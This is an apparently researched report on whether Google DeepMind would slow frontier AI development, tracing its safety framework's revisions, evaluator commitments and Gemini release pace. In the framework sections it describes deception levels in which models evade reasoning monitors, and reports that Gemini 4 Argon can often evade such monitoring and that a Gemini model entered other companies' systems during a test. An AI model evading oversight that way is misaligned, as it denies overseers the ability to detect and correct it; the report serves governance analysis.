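*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies to Amodei came the same day. Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Musk wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI, too, would have independent evaluators with employee-like access. Hassabis replied at 7 p.m.

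Hassabis wrote that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward". He said the details "need working through" but the direction was correct "for meeting this critical moment". He ended the post, which the Tribune's *Direction is correct* reprinted in full, by saying that this was also why "we" had recently proposed a standards body for frontier AI. So he welcomed the essay partly as support for his own plan, which dealt mostly with tests before release.

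By then he was chair, not chief executive, so he could not easily make a promise for Google in a post as Altman could for OpenAI, and he did not try. Berkowitz counted his post as the fourth big lab endorsing a slower pace, but this overstated what the chair had said on Google's behalf.

The companies' positions up to early December 2026 were as follows.

| Company | View of the direction | Embedded evaluators | Training and releases |
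|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed it | Committed on 12 September; METR staff have had access since October | Halted some training for a time after security incidents; went on releasing models |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed | Promised on 12 September; signed up four outside assessors in November | Halted some training for a time after security incidents; went on releasing products |
| xAI | Musk agreed | No known commitment | No known change |
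| Google | Hassabis agreed, as chair; Legg called it "worth considering" | No known commitment | No known change; released four new Gemini models |

Musk's agreement was more limited than it first sounded. He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

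In October, International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reported that all four companies had said they accepted evaluators with employee-like access. Its evidence doesn't support this for Google or xAI. It quotes Altman making the promise, but Hassabis and Musk had only endorsed the essay.

That evening David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He did not include Google, which had promised less. He wrote that if the two companies did not do so, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

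### Legg and the DeepMind Institute

Four days after the essay, Shane Legg gave the fullest response from anyone still working at the lab. He told the Financial Times that AI was advancing very fast and that its abilities must not outrun safety controls. He described Amodei's call to slow down as "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He also said the industry still had to discuss seriously how to carry it out, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

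This is the closest Legg is known to have come to stating a view on slowing down. It was more cautious than Hassabis's post, though Legg expected AGI soon, with a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028. He rejected claims by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI that AGI had already arrived.

Legg was speaking at the launch of the DeepMind Institute, which he leads with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. The institute aims to widen public discussion of AGI. One of its first three essays, by Dragan and her colleague Rohin Shah, was about whether people can follow a model's reasoning. The most advanced models write out part of their reasoning in words, so researchers can watch for bad intentions. Dragan and Shah saw a worrying decline in how easy the reasoning was to follow in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model. They thought that competition could weaken companies' incentives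 to keep reasoning readable and that regulation could help.

But they also argued that companies could go on building stronger models as long as they designed them so that their reasoning stayed readable. Under their rule, a lab would have to stop or change course when it could no longer follow its model's thinking. This is easier to check than whether a lab is "near AGI", and Google could apply the rule to Gemini without anyone else's consent. Both had signed the July letter as individuals, though, and Google has not made the rule a condition for continuing to train.

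Manyika said the only race Google wanted to be in was the race to get the technology right.

### The promise Google did not make

Hassabis's condition for slowing down, that others do so too, was not met in September because no rival offered to train more slowly by any stated amount. Google therefore broke no promise by carrying on. Embedded evaluators are a fairer test of whether Google would act when its rivals did. Anthropic had committed to them without waiting for others and OpenAI had followed within hours, so Google would have been the third company to commit.

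Both rivals then took steps to keep their commitments. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, and could publish their findings without prior approval apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

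As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. They worried that an evaluator might take trade secrets to a competitor. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. Google also has trade secrets to protect, which may be one reason for its caution, though it has not said so.

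OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

Google deserves credit for its work on outside testing and its talks about a standards body, but neither was a response to Amodei. In August, two weeks before his essay, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described a Google DeepMind pilot that used cryptographically secure environments to make benchmark results for private models more trustworthy. The talks, with Anthropic and OpenAI, grew out of Hassabis's July essay, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), which cites CNN.

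They would not do the same job either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends partly on how well a company monitors the models its staff use internally. Apollo had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The Hugging Face case still supports it, because OpenAI never meant to release one of the two models involved.

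In mid-November, AI companies were still doing much of their own safety testing. Google relied on automated tests and red-teaming for Gemini, in which specialists try to get around a model's safeguards, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Google has confirmed that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test, but Google is not known to have slowed any training or release as a result.

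### The White House accord

Google made its only commitment as a company that autumn on 29 September, when Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

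None of the accord's four layers of control limits how fast companies develop their models. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment both during training and after release, and to ensure that models do not access technical systems in unintended ways. In principle, these commitments could delay a model that misbehaved in training. But each company decides for itself what counts as a problem and when it has solved it, so the accord might delay a careful company by months without slowing a careless one.

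The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", requires an outside auditor or evaluator, but not the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) pointed out that it leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. It also specifies no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz was less happy, because OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He feared that OpenAI was retreating to the accord, the easier of its two promises and the only one Google had made. Google is due to choose an auditor by the end of 2026. That choice, and how much Google lets the auditor see, should give the first real evidence of how it interprets the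 commitment.

In his post about the signing, Pichai said that Google had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI over the previous two years and planned to invest more. He described Google's testing for misuse and misalignment before release and called the accord a platform for cooperation on safety standards, according to Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk*. These remarks don't suggest that Google planned a slower schedule.

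### Kavukcuoglu's priority

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run the lab since August, told the Financial Times in an interview published on 30 November that "being at the frontier is priority zero and Google is executing," according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). He credited recursive self-improvement with speeding up the development of Google's models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He said Google would keep humans overseeing the process because of the risk of losing control.

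Recursive self-improvement was the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed legislation with five elements, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He and Kavukcuoglu could still agree on some cases, such as a lab that lets models write code while people choose the research. But Amodei wanted a legal limit on how far self-improvement could go, while Kavukcuoglu presented it as the way Google had caught up.

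In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is racing to superintelligence to set a good example on safety, which pushes others to race as well. Google could fairly object that the competitor asking it to slow down has not slowed much itself. It could not make the same objection to embedded evaluators, because Anthropic now has them.

Neither Pichai nor Kavukcuoglu is known to have replied publicly to Amodei's essay by early December.

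### Hassabis on warnings and regulation

In October, Hassabis made two statements within about a week, one about danger and one about regulation, that seem to conflict.

At the Dublin summit where he called the year's AI hacking incidents "early warning shots", he also said that bigger ones could come within a year or two if security did not improve, according to The News International. He wanted companies and governments to put more effort into security. The warning fits his September post, and it makes his usual timing for a slowdown, during the final steps to AGI, hard to defend. That same month he put AGI two to three years away, so a serious incident could come before AGI, and a slowdown that waited for the final steps could start too late. His July plan avoids this problem because it would allow a slowdown before AGI.

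He then said in a WSJ Magazine profile that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" and argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better. The Free Press Journal wrote that this was in some tension with his warning in Dublin.

Part of it fits his complaint to Levin about outdated rules and his July plan, which would make tests compulsory only after they had been shown to work. Someone who believes this can want regulation urgently and still fear a bad law that nobody can change quickly.

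The remark is harder to reconcile with slowing down. Hassabis wants more time mainly because models are improving faster than scientists can understand them. If governments must wait for that understanding before they write rules, they may wait as long as the race lasts. Yet a slowdown binding every lab would probably need a rule, since Amodei, whose direction Hassabis called correct, expects some of the coordination to require government support. Lawmakers could address this with a temporary limit on training, which Hassabis has not proposed. They could justify the limit by the gaps in scientists' understanding and let it lapse when that understanding improves.

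## What Google's own safety rules say about stopping

Google DeepMind published the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google's rules on dangerous AI models, on 17 May 2024. The first version said when the company would halt work on such a model, and it credits Hassabis and Legg among the people who led the project. The lab has since revised the text three times, and it no longer includes the passage about halting.

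METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one.

### How the framework works

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the latest known, is dated 17 April 2026. It sets five critical capability levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if Google added no safeguards. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. The other two concern AI that speeds up or automates AI research. Version 3.1 also added two lower "tracked" levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

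Google tests for these abilities with "early warning evaluations" built around particular threats. Each critical level has an alert threshold set slightly below it, so that a model should reach the threshold before it becomes dangerous. When a model does, staff judge how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, with outside experts "as needed".

The plan usually has two kinds of safeguard. Security measures prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Deployment measures, such as training a model to refuse requests and watching for abuse, limit what users can do with it. Google then estimates the remaining risk. If the model has reached a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders get the model only after the "appropriate governance function" accepts the risk.

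In 2024 Google aimed to test its models each time their effective computing power grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 of its safety rules instead requires a full assessment before a new model's first external release, with lighter checks on later versions. Google says it also assesses risk during development, but the only firm deadline is now the release, a weakness shared by Hassabis's July plan for a standards body.

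It is hard to tell who would order a halt. The February 2025 version named three bodies that might approve a response plan: the lab's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Later versions name none. The new governance section is a single paragraph in which Google says it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization". In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review for the blog frontierrisk, a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI objected that the section does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Nobody outside Google would know whether Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu or Pichai could overrule a safety council.

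### The passage that disappeared

Under the 2024 version, if a model reached a warning threshold before its safeguards were ready, Google "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The second option weakened the first, because an additional protocol could be as mild as a more precise test. But the aim was still that no model should reach a critical level without adequate security, regardless of what other labs did.

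Google made a stronger promise a few days later, when it and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised that, in the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves, but the promise does not depend on what rivals do.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), released in February 2025, now says that if available safeguards are not enough, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". It also says that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". The possible hold is one of those protocols, so it too may depend on what competitors do. This condition is the closest the framework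 has come to Hassabis's position at Davos. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the new version in more cooperative language, calling the Seoul promises an important step in a "collective effort".

Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, omitted both passages. That June, the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Google belongs, had still described thresholds at which deployment or development "may be paused" as typical of such frameworks. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called version 3.0 the lab's "most comprehensive approach yet", which was true of the range of risks, since it added manipulation.

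| Version | Halting | Other developers | AI research levels | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Google "would" halt, or add protocols | No condition | Could speed up research, for example threefold; could automate it fully | Left for later |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Response plan "may involve" a halt | Adoption "may depend" on them | Speeds up progress, for example twofold; automates research at a competitive cost | Two levels, with no safeguard yet for the second |
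| 3.0, September 2025 | No mention of a halt | Their safeguards help decide what risk is acceptable | Has already sped up progress "substantially"; can do the work of any Google AI research team | Two levels, "illustrative only" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No mention of a halt | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 | One tracked level, with safeguards |

The deleted sentence said only what a plan "may involve", so removing it took away little that anyone could have enforced. The earlier change from "would" to "may" weakened the rules more. In February 2026, Anthropic also retreated by withdrawing its own pledge to pause.

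### What could still hold up training

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, replaced the old passage with a list of conditions under which a model's risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 tightened this list slightly by introducing the conditions with "if" instead of "if, for example".

A model that has not reached any of the levels is acceptable for further development and deployment, however fast Google is improving it. A model that has reached a misuse level needs adequate safeguards before Google deploys it externally, but the text exempts "internal deployment or further development". For the AI research levels, Google must also have safeguards before using the model internally in high-risk ways, such as automating AI research, but it can continue development without them.

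Only the security condition applies to further development. Google should protect the model weights to a recommended standard, which for most levels now means defending against insiders and well-equipped criminals. A lab that could not secure a dangerous model would presumably have to stop improving it, though the framework does not state this.

Even this condition has an exception that depends on rivals. Google may judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds the protection that others give to similar models. It applies the same reasoning to releases, which probably add little risk if another company's public model is just as capable and has few safeguards. Hassabis gave a similar reason for publishing Chinchilla in 2022, saying others already knew about the effect.

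The reasoning is sound for one release considered alone, because a criminal who can already get help from a rival's model gains little from Gemini. But every lab can make the same argument about the others, and the standard may then fall towards the weakest safeguards in use. If all the labs protected their models better, though, Google would have a harder time defending lax protection of its own. So the framework does respond to other companies' safeguards, but it doesn't address how fast they are training.

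### The levels closest to AGI

The framework's two levels for AI research deal with recursive self-improvement, one of the main fears about approaching AGI, though the framework does not mention Hassabis's definition of the term.

In 2024, a model would reach the first level if it "could" significantly accelerate research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Since September 2025, the model must already have been used to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the definition no longer includes a number. The level was meant to warn of an acceleration, but a model now reaches it only after one has happened. The alert threshold should still give some notice.

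A model reaches the second level when it can do the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. The framework says such a model might let whoever holds it build much stronger systems in a short time, which "could be catastrophic". It recommends protecting the model with the second-highest of five security levels defined by RAND. Google considers this the most important measure near AGI but is reluctant to promise it alone, and the framework says the whole industry must adopt it.

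Neither level comes with a limit on the speed of AI development. Version 2.0 did warn, in its list of future work, that such models might require measures beyond security and deployment safeguards, so that society could keep adapting as development accelerated. A temporary slowdown would be an obvious candidate. The later versions have no list of future work and no such measure.

Version 2.0 introduced two levels for deception. At the first, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. The remedy was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second level, monitoring would no longer be enough to rule this out, and Google offered no remedy beyond further research.

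Version 3.0 kept both levels but made them "illustrative only". Version 3.1 improved on this by making the first a tracked level. Google must now regularly assess a model that reaches it, and add safeguards if the risk from internal use is unacceptable. But the second level is gone. It covered the most worrying case, in which people can no longer catch a model misbehaving by reading its reasoning. This was also the case where Google had the best reason to stop. In their September essay, Dragan and Shah argued that labs should build only models whose reasoning stays readable, but the framework doesn't require this.

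### What Gemini models have reached

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but later concluded that it had not.

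Gemini 3 Pro reached no critical level, according to the same report. It again crossed the alert threshold for cyber, solving 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, but it solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer set from start to finish. Its score on AI research tasks was well below the alert threshold. In tests related to deception, it passed 3 of 11 challenges on awareness of its situation and 1 of 4 on stealth.

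Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the weapons alarm, although it did better than Deep Think on some of the biology tests. One reason is that Google had rewritten the level in the meantime, and now estimated how much extra harm a model would do in the real world instead of looking mainly at its abilities. This may well be a better measure, and Google kept the safeguards in place as a precaution. But the revision also shows that a company that writes its own thresholds can move a model back below one without changing the model.

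The results were more serious for Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon*. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the tracked level for stealth. Google responded with new safeguards, including a system that monitors AI agents and a team to deal with what it finds.

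Mowshowitz also reports that Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. The deleted second level concerned this kind of ability. The finding does not show that Argon would have reached that level, because a model that performs badly while hiding its intentions is less dangerous.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says in its headings on AI research that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" and that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. A few weeks later, Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement with speeding up Google's models. Both statements could be true if the gain is real but small. But the critical level depends on whether progress has accelerated "substantially", which Google does not define with a figure, and Google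 relies partly on its own information to decide whether that has happened. The head of the lab has an interest in telling investors that AI is speeding up the work, and an equally strong interest in the critical level not having been reached.

Google did hold back Argon's release, giving it first to a group of trusted cyber defenders. The company said it would "iterate on guardrails" before offering it more widely, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. This was a real sacrifice for a company that investors thought was falling behind. But Google's own teams and the trusted defenders would get the model without the cyber guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. There is no sign that Google stopped training because of any of these results.

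### The late documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Outsiders can judge whether Google follows its rules only if it publishes what its tests find. In 2023 Google and six other companies promised the White House they would publish a report on every significant new model they released to the public. At the Seoul summit, Google also promised to be open about how it was applying its safety rules and about any part that governments and other outsiders played in assessing risks.

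Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which normally describes a model's abilities and safety tests. A Google product manager said this was because the release was experimental, but within days people could use the model for free. Google published a six-page card about three weeks later and expanded it later in April after critics complained that it had little detail on safety.

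In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that outside testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute rigorously checked its models.

Google had a partial defence, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publication. But calling the model "experimental" is a poor excuse when anyone could use it and it had triggered the cyber warning. The dispute also matters for any agreement to slow down, because rules that apply only at release will be easy to evade if a lab can decide that a public release does not count as one.

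Google has since become much more forthcoming. Argon's 217-page safety report came out in October, within weeks of the limited launch. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, explains the company's approach for a general audience.

### Would the rules make Google stop?

The framework would not make Google stop training if no other lab stopped. It could delay a release, as it may have done with Argon. But Google could more easily call its own risk acceptable if rival models had weaker safeguards.

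The framework would not require Google to stop even if every other lab did. It has no clause about a shared pause, and the condition Google added in February 2025 concerned only whether others adopted similar protocols. Pichai could still decide to stop, as the framework does not prohibit it.

The Seoul promise is the exception, because it would oblige Google to stop developing a model whose risks it could not control, whatever anyone else was doing. But Google would decide for itself whether it could control the risks, and its current framework does not repeat the promise. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but under that law a regulator could hold Google only to what its framework contains. Mowshowitz thinks the practical decisions of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been reasonable so far, but that "no one is willing to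 commit to anything".

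## Gemini releases and Google's new leadership

Google's safety rules do not tie its pace to that of other labs, but its release dates give a rough idea of how fast it has moved. By most ways of counting, the gaps between new models narrowed in 2026, while Hassabis came to expect AGI sooner. The gaps should have widened if his belief in slowing down near AGI had influenced the schedule.

### The release record

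The table lists when Google announced its main Gemini models and the number of days between flagships, meaning the strongest general-purpose model of each new version. Flash models, which are faster and cheaper, do not count as flagships, except for 2.0 Flash, which began the second generation before there was a 2.0 Pro.

| Announced | Model | Days since last flagship | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2023 | 1.0 | – | Largest version followed in February 2024 |
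| 15 February 2024 | 1.5 Pro | 71 | Selected developers and businesses first |
| 14 May 2024 | 1.5 Flash | | |
| 11 December 2024 | 2.0 Flash | 300 | Experimental |
| 25 March 2025 | 2.5 Pro | 104 | Experimental |
| 17 April 2025 | 2.5 Flash | | Preview |
| 18 November 2025 | 3 Pro | 238 | Preview |
| 17 December 2025 | 3 Flash | | |
| 19 February 2026 | 3.1 Pro | 93 | Preview |
| July 2026 | 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash Cyber | | Cyber model for selected partners and governments only |
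| 2 September 2026 | 3.8 Flash | | |
| 30 September 2026 | 4 Argon | 223 | Restricted until 13 October |
| 28 October 2026 | 4 Carbon | 28 | Restricted until 10 November |
| By 18 November 2026 | 4 Hydrogen | | Built for speed |
| 18 November 2026 | 4 Neon | | Mid-range |

Hydrogen is the only Gemini 4 model in this report without an exact release date. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, places its release between 13 October and 18 November and calls the run of releases a sharp change from the lab's earlier, slower pace.

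The gaps that ended in 2024 averaged 186 days, those in 2025 averaged 171 and those in 2026 averaged 115. The 2026 average is that low largely because Carbon came only four weeks after Argon. Without Carbon it would be 158 days, still the shortest of the three.

The pattern is smoother across whole generations. Google took 371 days to go from 1.0 to 2.0, 342 days from 2.0 to 3, and 316 days from 3 to 4, so each gap was about a month shorter than the last. But this depends on dating the second generation from its Flash model. Counting instead from the experimental 2.0 Pro, which Google released on 5 February 2025, makes the gaps 427, 286 and 316 days. This is the only count on which 2026 looks slower, by a month, and Google missed its own date for a flagship that year.

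Seven gaps are too few to establish a trend, and the steps between models are not equal. Argon began a new generation, while 3.1 Pro revised an old one. Neon is the weakest example of a step. Google places it between Carbon, for the hardest projects, and Hydrogen, for quick everyday work, though the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it slightly above Carbon, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. A company can also increase its number of releases by splitting one advance into several products.

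Release dates don't show when training began or how much computing power it took. Argon and Carbon came out so close together that Google must have been developing them at the same time. Decisions also take months to reach customers. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that the improvements in Gemini 4 came largely from bets the lab had made six or seven months earlier, with no sudden change since. If Google had decided in September to train more slowly, the effect might not have shown until spring 2027.

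The release dates measure how often Google gives its customers a reason to switch and pressures its rivals to move faster. By that standard, Google pushed harder in autumn 2026 than at any time since Gemini began.

### A shrinking forecast

Hassabis's forecasts for AGI moved more than the release dates did.

| When | His forecast | Latest flagship |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 3 Pro |
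| January 2026 | Even odds by the end of the decade | 3 Pro |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | 3.1 Pro |
| August 2026 | "Close at hand" | 3.1 Pro |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 4 Argon |

The December and May figures come from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, which relies on interviews Hassabis gave to Axios. In October he told WSJ Magazine that he was "updating nearer and nearer", but reports differ on his old and new estimates. The Tom's Guide headline gives 2028, while its text gives 2028 or 2029, which is two to three years from October 2026. The article gives his previous estimate as three to five years. That fits his remark in May, since three to five years from then is 2029 to 2031, but it does not fit the five to ten years he gave in December unless he revised his estimate in between.

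His AGI forecast moved about four years earlier in ten months if measured from the middle of the December range, but only a year or two earlier if measured from the even odds he gave at Davos. Tom's Guide reports that after Google's developer conference in May, he acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. That aim gives him a reason to quote the early end of his range.

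Even so, the October forecast is awkward for him because in 2024 he said an international project would be the best path for the final few years before AGI. If AGI is two to three years away, those years have started, and Google began them by announcing four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks.

The forecasts and the releases probably have a common cause. When research goes well, a lab has more to ship and its leaders expect AGI sooner. So a lab that waits for AGI to look close before it slows down will face that decision when its own models and its rivals' are improving fastest. Nothing in the record suggests that Google would find it easier to stop then.

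### Why Gemini 3.5 Pro never came

Pichai said at the developer conference in May 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro would launch in June, but it did not. The 223 days between 3.1 Pro and Argon may therefore not be a sign of restraint.

Google reportedly delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because it was not good enough. The company found that the model fell short at coding, according to Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations*, which cites Bloomberg. In late June, Google added more programming examples to the training data, but this helped less than it had hoped, so it restarted training. *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) describes coding as only part of the problem, so there may be other causes, but no known account lists safety as one of them.

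Google did not mention safety in its statement either. It said it was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and "shipping quickly across a wide range of models". If safety had been the cause, Google would have had good reason to say so, because caution would look better for the company than weak coding.

The claim that Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. In August it said Google might have dropped the model internally and might start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap, according to 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). The model had appeared in public once by then, on a site called Arena, and a user's screenshots suggested that it vanished within half an hour. Later events support the claim, as Free Press Journal reports that Neon replaced Argon and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Google's larger models seem to have gone straight from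 3.1 to 4.

Other releases continued in the meantime. InternetUA's *Google знову відклала Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026) describes three Flash models that Google introduced in July. One of them, 3.6 Flash, scored 49% on the coding test DeepSWE, against 37% for the model it replaced. Google offered another, 3.5 Flash Cyber, only to selected partners and government bodies, because it finds security flaws and criminals could use the same skill. Google evidently does not hide it when it restricts a model for safety reasons.

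A delay like that of 3.5 Pro gives society a few more months before a stronger model arrives, but Google spent those months training harder, which is nearly the opposite of what Hassabis wants. The episode is more useful for testing the industry's fear that a lab that misses one generation will never catch up. Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on 16 July, and in August SemiAnalysis, using the Artificial Analysis index, ranked Google eighth among AI labs, behind Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese open-model developers. By Google's account, Neon ranked third among all models on that index in November. Google recovered within months of missing a flagship, but it never stopped training, so this is only weak evidence that a lab could survive a real pause.

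### Argon's thirteen days

On 30 September, Google limited Argon to its own teams and vetted cyber defenders, citing safety, and set no date for wider release. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini model products, told CNBC that such a rollout "gives us more confidence" and put a model with strong defensive skills into defenders' hands early, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. Google would widen access when it was convinced that the model was robust enough, wrote Schenck (2026) in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* adds that US government agencies were to test the model first and that Google would monitor its reasoning and actions so that it could stop the model if necessary. Google had reason to be cautious, since its testers could not rule out that Argon was nearing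 several danger thresholds.

The restriction lasted thirteen days. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

Google released Carbon the same way. It announced the model on 28 October as its strongest (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). According to Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google limited access at first because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The article also reports that, with its usual protections switched off, Carbon solved 54.8% of the tasks in ExploitGym, a test of exploitation skills. Google opened the model to everyone on 10 November, again after thirteen days (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

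Two weeks with a small group can expose flaws and give defenders time to patch their systems. But it would be a little surprising for two different models to need exactly the same time if test results had decided when each was ready, so the timing looks more like a schedule. It may be a coincidence, and outside testers may have had both models before the announcements. Hassabis's July plan would have given testers up to 30 days.

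In November the order changed, and the general model came first. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it on the 18th in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Paying subscribers could use it as it rolled out, and a special version for cyber defenders was to follow within days. Google said that Neon kept Carbon's protections against severe misuse, so it may not have needed the same limited start.

Doubts about Argon's performance do not explain its restricted initial release. Artificial Analysis reportedly rated it level with GPT-6 Astra, though Bloomberg had reported before the launch that some people at Google feared it would not match its rivals. Mowshowitz called it a substantial advance for Google, but he did not switch to it from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

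The restriction also did not slow work inside Google. Voice of Sikkim reports that thousands of employees were already using Argon when Google announced it. A group of Argon agents had found ways to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory across the company's data centres, which is useful to a lab short of memory. For those thirteen days, Google had the full benefit of Argon in building its successors, while customers got no benefit from it.

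### The handover

Hassabis was in charge when Google missed the June date for 3.5 Pro. On 5 August, with the model still unreleased, Alphabet announced that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu, who had been the lab's chief technology officer and Google's chief AI architect, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive. He is a senior vice president and reports to Pichai.

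Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he was giving up his operational duties "to focus on the big picture and help influence what is to come", ETV Bharat reported. He also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. It is unclear whether he chose the timing himself or Alphabet wanted someone else to fix Gemini, and both could be true.

The timing is unfortunate for efforts to slow down, because Hassabis gave up control of the models just as AI, by his account, was reaching the stage that needs the most care. He can still try to persuade Pichai, governments and other labs, and he has more time to do it. But before August he could have held a model back for a month on his own judgement, at least until Pichai objected, whereas now he would have to ask Kavukcuoglu.

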